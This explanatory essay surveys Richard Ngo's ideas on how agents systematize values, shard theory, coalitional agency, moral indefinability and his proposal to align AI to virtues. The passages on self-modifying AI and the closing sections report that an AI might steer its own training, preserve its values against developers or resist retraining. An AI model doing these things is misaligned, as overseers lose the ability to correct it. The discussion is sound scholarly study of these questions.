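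Ngo has also questioned the distinction between ends and means that Ruthenis relies on. In a separate note, he compares values to genes. The genes for chlorophyll came early, and many other plant genes now depend on them. As a result, they hardly ever change, and other genes evolve in ways that help pass them on. This can make chlorophyll look like the "terminal" gene and the rest look instrumental. Ngo thinks that early values are similarly entrenched, and that strategies for achieving them can become entrenched in turn. A commenter objected that individual genes do compete to spread themselves, so the analogy misdescribes evolution. Still, if Ngo is right about minds, an agent may have no fixed list of ultimate values to check W against.

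### Prediction, and what people say they value

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, doubted that systematization was a special process. He drew on predictive processing, a neuroscience theory that describes the brain as a stack of models. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives an error signal when the prediction is wrong. The brain can reduce the error by changing the prediction or by acting to make it come true. In Kulveit's example, the brain starts with a fixed expectation about body temperature. Sensations of cold then lead it to learn a general goal of staying warm, and later goals about clothing. Every level constantly adjusts to the levels above and below it. Kulveit thought the stability of most of the stack was what needed explaining.

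Ngo classed this as low-level systematization, like forming the concept of a cat. He was more interested in why some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence, which a process running constantly in everyone doesn't explain. Kulveit suggested that much high-level systematizing is the same process applied to language. A famous phrase about inalienable rights may have caught on because it felt right, without anyone deriving it from other values. He added that the machine learning of the time looked more like this fuzzy, intuitive thinking than abstract reasoning.

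Kulveit also doubted that many self-described hardcore utilitarians had systematized their values. They seemed to him more like people whose confused verbal part fights their other parts and sometimes suppresses them. A commenter who agreed compared a simple moral principle to a map of one's values. Someone can choose to obey the map when it is wrong, but their real values remain, and they will probably feel bad.

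Jonathan Haidt's interviews offer some support for this. He read people stories about a family that ate its dog, a woman who used her flag as a rag, and the man with the chicken, and asked them to explain anything they thought was wrong. The University of Pennsylvania students, most of whom tolerated the chicken story, were just as likely as the other eleven groups to say that seeing such acts would bother them. They still felt disgust but didn't base their moral judgments on it. Ngo could say that this is what happens when one value takes over from another, but it also means the old reaction can survive and might regain its influence.

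### Habit, status and reputation

The commenter who brought up Haidt's work thought that systematizing values might be part of a broader modern Western habit. On this account, scientific thinking taught people to look for general principles, and they then applied the method to morality. The commenter told of an assistant to the Dalai Lama who gave a talk and seemed baffled when the audience asked what his beliefs implied in other settings. He appeared to treat each piece of knowledge as a story with its own use. The commenter also cited the writer David Chapman, who argues that religious fundamentalism is modern for a similar reason, since people in a traditional culture simply follow customs, while fundamentalists build a system of justifications to defend them.

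An anecdote about one speaker is weak evidence, and Haidt's groups differed in many ways besides education. But if the habit is cultural, a language model could learn it without any built-in preference for simplicity, because its training text contains a lot of moral argument by people who have the habit.

A further commenter had asked years earlier why people simplify their morality, and now offered four explanations:

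- People want to reason explicitly about their values, so they have to put them into words or symbols, and human limits on this kind of reasoning force them to simplify.
- Moral philosophers compete for status, and their peers judge a theory by how simple it is and how many common intuitions it fits.
- In everyday life, people want to show that they have the values their community approves of, which is easier if those values are clear and not too complicated.
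- People carry over a taste for simplicity from their beliefs, where it works well, to their values, where it may not.

The commenter wasn't sure how these explanations applied to AI. The first suggests that an AI able to reason with more complicated rules would simplify its values less than we do. Competition for status may have no close equivalent in training, but the wish to display approved values does have one if developers reward an AI for explaining its intentions clearly. The fourth explanation seems the easiest to apply to AI, since one network learns both beliefs and values, and a method that simplifies its beliefs could easily affect its values.

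### An AI that can change itself

One commenter liked Ngo's account as a description of training but not of what happens when an AI reflects on its own values. Ngo asked why it wouldn't apply there, since it seemed to fit people who reflect on their values. The commenter answered that an AI that suddenly became able to modify itself might do so for idiosyncratic reasons, without the guardrails people have. One could still call the result systematization, but it would have a different cause from the gradual simplification in training.

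Another commenter thought people would face the same danger once they could alter their own brains. Ordinary experience changes an adult only in familiar ways, but a comparable amount of further training might change a model much more, and in stranger ways. This difference weakens Ngo's use of human examples, because people can't quickly remove a motive by reading philosophy.

But an AI may not need direct access to its weights to influence its values. A reader asked whether steering one's own training would take an understanding of neural networks far beyond what humans have. Ngo said it probably would in general, but not in limited cases. If he decided to think about strawberries all day, every day, his values would probably become more strawberry-related. A model could similarly dwell on a value so that further training would strengthen it.

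### Shards and coalitions

Shard theory describes a mind as a set of learned motives, or shards, that become active in different situations. Its advocates give the example of a baby who learns to grab juice that it can see, because the taste is rewarding. Later the baby turns round to find juice that it knows is behind it, and the reward reinforces that too. This gradually connects the shard to the baby's model of the world. Other shards form around other rewards, and once the baby can plan, they compete to influence which plan it chooses. The plan also has to be coherent, or the baby would keep turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult.

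Ngo is sympathetic to this picture but thinks it omits the possibility that bargaining leaves some shards with almost no power, as happens to honesty when someone becomes a utilitarian. He is therefore sceptical when people cite shards as a reason to think AI risk very unlikely. Even if an AI had a shard that cares about people, a coalition of other shards might be able to ignore it.

Elsewhere Ngo complained that shard theory is hardly a theory, since many machine learning researchers already assume that networks are sets of rules of thumb. He wanted to know how simple habits combine into agents that pursue long-term goals, and he thought shard theory's advocates were too busy attacking the idea of a rational maximizer to ask. One advocate replied that the theory is about how intelligence develops from smaller parts, but agreed that there was a substantial gap.

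Ngo's own model of bargaining within a mind, in *Coalitional agency*, assumes that an agent's goals are aware enough of their situation to defend themselves and that they can make lasting agreements. The second assumption is awkward because a cleverer later self has good reason to break a bad promise made by an earlier one. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can hardly expect its future self to keep the commitments it makes now. The squiggle-maximizing AI is a limiting case of this model, in which the goal of systematizing has unlimited bargaining power.

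In 2025, after leaving OpenAI, Ngo tried to make the idea more precise. If several agents that each maximize expected utility merge into one, the standard result is an agent that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities. He imagined Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. No choice of weights makes their merged agent prefer to share the cake. With ten slices and weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, giving Alice everything scores 6, while an even split scores 5. With equal weights, every division scores 5.

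Ngo corrected this part of the post after a reader challenged it. He had originally written that the best Alice and Bob could do was agree on something like a coin toss over who would get priority. The reader pointed out that agents who value every slice equally would happily gamble, and would let the cake go to whoever was cheaper to supply. Ngo agreed, but said such a deal gives each of them a reason to lie about costs beforehand and to back out afterwards. In his revision, he added that a maximizer of expected utility cannot prefer the coin toss to both of its outcomes, because the toss is worth only their average, and stressed that the loser would want to break the agreement.

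He therefore proposed that the parts of a mind agree on procedures that each does best by following honestly, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses. They might settle beliefs through a kind of betting market, choose plans by auction, and decide on values by a vote in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose two parts each have half the votes, and each values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. Voting for their favourites gives each an average of 0.5. If both value a compromise at 0.7, they should both vote for it.

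This suggests a better answer to Ruthenis than a taste for simplicity. The agent would adopt W because X, Y and Z are each better satisfied under it than in conflict, though the compromise may not be simple. Ngo notes a flaw: parts can win concessions by starting from extreme positions. One commenter on the 2023 post also expected most of the original drives to lose out, since people often resolve inner conflicts by making one interest serve another.

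Other critics questioned the comparison between a mind and a group. One argued that if a deal can't be improved for one party without hurting another, it amounts to maximizing a weighted average of the parties' utilities, at least if they sometimes toss coins. Ngo replied that a married couple could avoid every inconsistency by making one of them dictator, but neither would trust the other with that much power, so they accept some waste. Another critic observed that the parts of one body survive or die together, which gives them much more reason to cooperate than separate people have. The same may be true of the parts of a neural network, since developers train the whole network at once. If so, those parts may bargain less than Ngo supposes.

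### Evidence that could separate the explanations

An experiment could put an agent in a situation like the reform that ruins Bob, remind it of what it used to value, and give it time to think. If it had only lost sight of its reasons, as Ruthenis suggests, it should go back to protecting Bob. If its values had changed as Ngo describes, it should keep the broad value, perhaps explaining that the old one was confused. Researchers could also compare two groups of agents with the same number of starting values, one whose values conflict and one whose values are clear and compatible. Ngo's account predicts more systematizing in the first group, while Ruthenis's predicts that systematizing depends more on how much time an agent spends reasoning on a large scale.

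Researchers could test for bargaining by teaching the same values to several copies of a model in different orders. The copies should end up with similar broad values if the pull towards simplicity is strong, but the order should make a lasting difference if early goals lock in their influence. Training models on text with little moral philosophy would help show how much of the tendency to simplify is picked up from that philosophy. Researchers could also check whether people hold to simple principles when they answer anonymously, with no reputation to protect.

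Testing Kulveit's doubt requires comparing what agents say with what they do. Huang and colleagues found that AI models profess nearly identical values but often act otherwise, which fits the doubt. A model might give welfare as its only principle and still refuse to tell a lie that would increase welfare. Its explanation would then have become simpler without any change in its values.

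## Ngo on utilitarianism, moral realism and virtue

Ngo once largely accepted utilitarianism, his main example of a systematized value. In 2017 he thought broadly utilitarian reasoning should settle the most important decisions. By 2026 he had rejected consequentialism, the wider view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, and wanted AI companies to train their models to have virtues. He had doubted from the start that a simple theory could capture morality, and these doubts anticipate the conflict he later described between simplicity and conservatism.

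### Three kinds of moral reasoning

In *Utilitarianism and its discontents* (October 2017), Ngo described human morality as a "hodge-podge" of intuitions that evolved because they helped people cooperate. He doubted that any theory could fit them all, so he proposed a different approach for each area of life. Virtues such as honesty and kindness should guide personal life. Firm rules, like those against theft and murder, should govern how members of a society treat each other. Reasoning about consequences should decide high-stakes policy questions that the rules don't cover, including which rules to have.

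Ngo thought each method would do badly outside its own area. People would enjoy breakfast in bed less if their partner had made it for the good of society. If people could do anything they liked as long as they meant well, society would split into self-righteous factions. Ngo acknowledged that these are arguments about consequences, so he was using consequentialist reasoning to justify the whole scheme. He still wanted people to follow virtues and rules for their own sake. For example, someone with a deep aversion to murder might refuse to kill one person to save many, while admitting that the killing would lead to a better outcome.

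A utilitarian also has to say what there should be more of. If it is happiness, the ideal life might be spent attached to a machine that stimulates the brain's pleasure circuits. If it is satisfied preferences, the best policy might be to give everyone strong desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as wanting their books in alphabetical order. Ngo concluded that there was no reason to expect a "best" quantity to maximize, because any formula will probably reach its maximum at some extreme, and human intuitions are suited to normal conditions. He settled for "welfare", meaning whatever good lives have more of than bad ones. The term is vague, but any reasonable definition would favour relieving extreme poverty.

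He had no good answer for extreme cases, such as an infinite universe in which nothing anyone does changes the total. He suggested treating ethics like science, where researchers keep a good theory even when a few observations contradict it.

### Moral indefinability

In 2019 Ngo developed these doubts into what he called moral indefinability, the claim that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every dilemma while also being simple, precise and non-arbitrary. Philosophers sometimes give up an intuition about a particular case to keep their theory tidy, but Ngo expected that they would eventually have to accept less tidy theories. An acceptable theory might leave important questions open, or switch from one principle to another when the number of lives at stake passes some threshold.

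One of his examples is the repugnant conclusion, a problem made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In a version with invented numbers, ten people each have a welfare of 100. Adding ten more people with decent lives, at 40 each, harms nobody and so seems no worse. Giving all twenty people 75 instead seems better, because it is fairer and raises total welfare from 1,400 to 1,500. Adding another twenty people at 25 each brings the total to 2,000, and giving all forty 52 raises it to 2,080. Repeating these steps eventually produces a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and if no step made things worse, this world is at least as good as the first.

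Most people find that unacceptable. To avoid it, they must reject a step that looks harmless in a small group, or allow it only up to some arbitrary number of people. The philosopher Arrhenius proved that every theory of population ethics implies at least one of a certain set of conclusions that most people reject. This strongly supports Ngo's claim as it applies to populations, but his claim covers all of ethics.

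His second argument is more general. Many concepts have no precise boundaries. For example, no exact definition separates tables from desks or settles whether a virus is alive. Ngo thinks the same is probably true of contentment, boredom and many other experiences that matter morally. If so, a theory based on increasing contentment has no exact definition of what to count.

Some philosophers who deny objective moral facts hope to get precision another way, by asking what an idealized version of a person would believe after long reflection. Ngo objects that there is no single idealized version. The result might depend on how the person reflects and on which moods or desires they start from. The idealized version might also be persuaded by Ngo's arguments and stop looking for a precise theory.

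A commenter accepted that reflection could lead the same person to several different conclusions, and that someone who reached one might be horrified by another. But the commenter thought the original person would find each of them broadly acceptable, so we could simply pick one. Somebody would have to, the commenter thought, because any being powerful enough to set up safeguards for the whole universe would run into hard moral cases. This is a good answer to the worry that indefinability would leave us unable to act, but it largely concedes Ngo's point, since the choice among acceptable conclusions is arbitrary.

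Ngo saw no principled reason to think people could ever complete ethics, except by raising future generations without the intuitions that stand in the way, a prospect he found horrifying.

### More good without a maximum

Ngo thought that utilitarians still had something useful to say despite this indefinability. He had been calling himself "utilitarian-ish" or "90 percent utilitarian", and in *Scope-sensitive ethics* (Ngo, 2021) he gave a name, scope sensitivity, to the part of utilitarianism he wanted to keep. A scope-sensitive person endorses actions that are expected to bring more of what intuitively makes lives good, such as happiness, or less of what makes them bad, such as suffering. They also tend to endorse an action much more strongly when its effects are much larger.

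The word "tend" is deliberate because it allows exceptions. A utilitarian must in principle kill everyone alive if happier beings would replace them. Scope-sensitive people can refuse to do this, favour their friends and value things besides welfare, as long as they generally prioritise larger effects. In practice, even a deontologist could be nearly as scope-sensitive as a utilitarian if one of their rules was to save the world when it is in danger.

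One reader of *Scope-sensitive ethics* asked why caring more about people close to us was a problem for utilitarianism, since it might be an evolutionary bug we should correct. Ngo answered that hardly any utilitarians value a stranger as much as their spouse. If a theory has two requirements and everyone agrees to ignore one, he would rather defend a theory with only the other. This is a practical argument for leaving out impartiality, and does not show that impartiality is mistaken. The reader pointed out that impartiality does affect behaviour, for instance when people choose between an expensive present and a donation.

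Another reader worried about the phrase "in expectation". If every extra unit of happiness counts equally, a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh any ordinary good. A third suggested scoring an amount of good *x* with a function *S*(*x*) that always rises but never exceeds a fixed limit. If *S* runs from 0 to 1, a one-in-a-million chance can add no more than a millionth to the expected score, however large the benefit. But near the limit, even vast improvements hardly change the score. Ngo wanted larger effects to matter much more, so using the function would weaken the intuition he was trying to keep.

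He acknowledged that people could call themselves scope-sensitive but make so many exceptions that they never act on scope sensitivity. He doesn't specify in his definition how many exceptions are too many.

### Moral realism as convergence

Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral facts. In *Science-informed normativity* (May 2022), Ngo proposed asking how far people's values converge as their ontologies improve, instead of the usual yes-or-no question of whether such facts exist. Realism is favoured if people whose values started far apart would end up close together, and anti-realism if people with similar values could end up far apart.

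In Ngo's example of convergence, an egoist cares only about their own pleasure, while a utilitarian cares about everyone's. Both come to accept Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. Parfit imagined surgeons dividing a person's brain and putting each half into a different body. Neither survivor has a better claim to be the original person, and it seems odd to say the original has no connection to either. The utilitarian's values can stay much the same, but the egoist no longer has one clearly defined future self to care about. Ngo thinks a reasonable egoist would begin to care somewhat about anyone who is partly them. This brings the egoist closer to the utilitarian, though the egoist may still not care about strangers at all.

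In Ngo's example of diverging values, two people oppose coercion, but only one comes to object to using guilt on themselves. Neither seems to have made a mistake, so a better understanding of the mind has led them to disagree.

Whether people's values converge depends on which changes count as reasonable, because people can always keep their values apart by refusing to update them. Ngo treated reasonableness as another question of convergence. If people's standards of rationality would converge as they learned more, "reasonable" could mean whatever fits those final standards. This is partly circular, since people would have to use their present standards to judge which revisions were improvements. He was more optimistic about convergence on rationality than on morality, because decision theory and related fields increasingly constrain what counts as rational. His best guess was that some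 questions about rationality would still have no complete answer.

One such constraint is the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Ngo adds that the threat of losing becomes more persuasive in a bigger world. If two people care only about wealth but one is slightly more impatient, the patient one's fortune might gain 1 per cent on the other's every year. After a century the patient person is about 2.7 times as rich, which the impatient one might not mind. After a thousand years the ratio is about 21,000. This makes impatience look very costly, but someone who really prefers to have money sooner still got what they wanted.

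The argument that moved Ngo furthest towards realism came from functional decision theory. An agent using the more standard causal decision theory asks what its choice will cause. An agent using functional decision theory treats its choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running. The two theories recommend different choices in the prisoner's dilemma when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A selfish causal agent defects, because it gets more by defecting whatever its copy does. Its copy reasons identically, so they get 1 each. A selfish functional agent realizes that both will make the same choice, compares 3 with 1, and cooperates.

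Ngo was struck that a better theory of choice could make a selfish agent act more like an altruistic one, in a way that resembles the moral idea of acting only as you would want everyone to act. He wrote that this made him understand for the first time how moral realism "might be a coherent concept", though he also called the theory very incomplete. In the puzzle, the agent cooperates with its copy as a strategy, without any change in its values. The argument gives it no reason to cooperate with someone whose choice is unrelated to its own.

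### Values that might not survive

Also in 2022, Ngo asked which human values would survive if people adopted much better ontologies, and worried that few would. He began with theorems showing that agents who do not maximize expected utility will make choices that predictably lose them money. He saw no principled difference between an agent losing money and spending it on something it values. Someone who keeps losing bets might be irrational, or might enjoy betting and be willing to pay for it.

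But a taste or distaste for betting is an odd value to hold once one realizes that every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet. Ngo suspected that many values have this problem. Evolution gave people drives that were rough guides to reproducing, and people then learned rules of thumb for satisfying those drives. These rules tend to use messy concepts that are hard to keep caring about once one understands them deeply, especially at a large scale. Even happiness might not make much sense to someone who completely understood minds.

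Thane Ruthenis, who later debated systematization with Ngo, replied that real values survive because people redefine them in new terms. People did not stop valuing each other when they learned that human bodies are collections of atoms. A child who expects cake and finds none still likes cake. Ruthenis thought believers who lose their faith similarly discover that the world contains less of what they value, and look for other things in it that they care about.

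Others answered that God is not like a cake, because many believers think God's existence is what makes other things good. One imagined a robot that values only pleasant experiences and learns that nothing in its universe can have them. Ruthenis accepted that the robot would have nothing left to value, but said its values would be the same. He also suggested that values might be whatever survives a change of ontology. That definition would settle the argument, but it would not help predict which of an agent's present concerns will last.

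Another critic objected to the betting example. Buying groceries involves some risk but is very different from gambling, the critic argued, and a person who dislikes gambling can still dislike it after learning some probability theory. This seems right, and it weakens Ngo's argument. A concept can be useless in a fundamental theory and still refer to something people care about. Ngo himself argued this when he doubted that a superintelligence would end up valuing only tiny molecular patterns.

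### Altruism and justice

In 2017 Ngo wanted to weaken people's desire for retribution, because it had been used to justify so many atrocities, and he called punishment a regrettable evil. He later gave reward and punishment a much more central place in a toy model of ethics. In this model, society is a group of learners who receive rewards from their surroundings and from each other. Altruism means trying to increase other people's rewards. Justice means trying to ensure that people get more reward when they act altruistically and justly, and less when they don't.

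Justice and altruism can easily conflict. The simplest way to promote justice is to punish bad behaviour, which lowers some people's rewards. The simplest way to be altruistic is to help those who are worst off, but if some of them are badly off because they behaved badly, helping them may encourage more bad behaviour. Ngo thinks modern ethics has become so focused on altruism that many people, especially utilitarians, treat it as the whole of morality. Thoughtful utilitarians value justice as a means to welfare, but he thinks they neglect it in practice.

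Readers objected that the world is not just. They argued that most of a person's welfare depends on their country of birth, which nobody chooses, so helping the global poor hardly rewards misbehaviour. Ngo softened his wording but replied that a country's condition depends partly on what earlier generations did, and that the same reasoning about incentives applies if countries or peoples are treated as the agents.

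That reply changes who is being rewarded, because a newborn did not choose the policies of fifty years ago, and making the child poorer cannot improve them. One reader gave the example of a hungry child whose parent spends the family's money on alcohol. Feeding the child makes it easier for the parent to keep drinking, but the reader was unwilling to abandon people born into such situations. Ngo agreed that nobody should abandon them and that there must be some balance. He still thought that influencing the people who make choices should usually come first, because their behaviour affects so many others.

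Ngo linked the model to a broader argument against consequentialism, that people have to know who is acting before they can decide how to act. Someone who made a new choice every ten seconds, with no loyalty to earlier plans, could not carry out a plan. He thinks that justice and other moral intuitions similarly hold a society together so that it can act as one agent, and that something closer to virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, describes this better than consequentialism does. A reader answered that a consequentialist can still plan if their values stay fairly stable, and can take precautions against anything likely to corrupt those values.

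While Ngo was finishing the post, a man began shouting and throwing a guitar in the street outside Ngo's house in San Francisco. Ngo and his friends hesitated until a passing driver confronted the man. Ngo thought this showed why people need to cultivate courage, since they easily give in to small fears when they weigh up each case. In 2017 he could have agreed, but he would have said that courage was worth cultivating because of its consequences.

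### Virtues as a target for AI

In early 2026 Ngo applied this thinking to AI in *Aligning to Virtues*. He argued that the three usual targets for an AI's values all lead to struggles over power:

- An AI that pursues certain outcomes has a reason to gain power in order to bring them about. People who want other outcomes, prefer other methods or distrust the AI will then resist, even if its values are an average of everyone's.
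- An AI that follows fixed rules is safer, but rules are often too strict or too loose, and something harmless for one AI to do might be harmful if a million did it. People will also fight over who writes the rules and who can train them away.
- An obedient AI can help its user harm everybody else, whether the user is a terrorist or a would-be dictator.

Ngo would rather have politicians with integrity, honour, kindness and a sense of duty than any of these types, and he proposes that developers aim for similar virtues in AI. A rule against lying still allows someone to mislead people with true statements, but an honest person tries to be understood correctly. Virtues also let an AI use what it knows about its situation. For example, it could treat an instruction differently if it came from a president, or if a million copies of the AI had received the same instruction.

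Virtuous AIs might trust each other and be harder to corrupt. Researchers already worry that an AI will find ways to preserve its values when developers try to change them. Ngo points out that this ability would be useful if the values were good, and might make it safer to release models that anyone can retrain. But mistakes would also be harder to correct, since an AI with slightly wrong virtues might resist retraining too.

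Ngo also claims that people agree more about virtues than about outcomes. Several commenters thought that people agree mainly on the words for virtues. One asked what an AI would have a duty to, and whether its honour would be the kind that leads to killings. Another noted how easily people use virtues to excuse aggression, for example by deciding that attacking an opponent is just because the opponent has acted dishonourably. Ngo had already said that AIs would probably need different virtues from human leaders, and that researchers had yet to define them. He promised to explain his conception of virtue in a later series of posts, and one commenter found the proposal hard to judge without them.

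A committed consequentialist objected that outcomes are what matter. They argued that if an AI ran the air safety agency, we would care whether planes crashed, not whether the AI had an admirable character. Someone replied that a powerful AI whose only goal was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes and kill anyone able to build more. Both examples are caricatures, since an honest and kind official would also try to prevent crashes, and a sensible consequentialist would care about more than crashes.

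A harder question was how anyone would choose the virtues without asking which ones have the best consequences. Ngo suggested relying on the cultural processes that produced existing virtues, letting different people give their AIs different virtues, comparing virtues with qualities we already value, and reasoning about their consequences. Asked whether AIs would need consequentialist values as well, he said it depended on definitions. He added that someone who loves another person will naturally want things to go well for them, so an AI that learned to love might work out parts of consequentialism for itself.

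This answer makes his position more plausible, but it also brings back the problem of systematization. Like the woman who became a utilitarian, an AI that starts with several virtues might come to value only welfare. Ngo expects an agent strongly committed to honesty to resist clever arguments for a white lie. That may be true of people with settled characters, but the post gives no evidence that an AI would keep its virtues rather than replace them with simpler values. It would also be hard to check. Ngo accepts that virtues give an AI more room for judgement, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. He also accepts that developers would still need to test models in situations the models wrongly believe are real.
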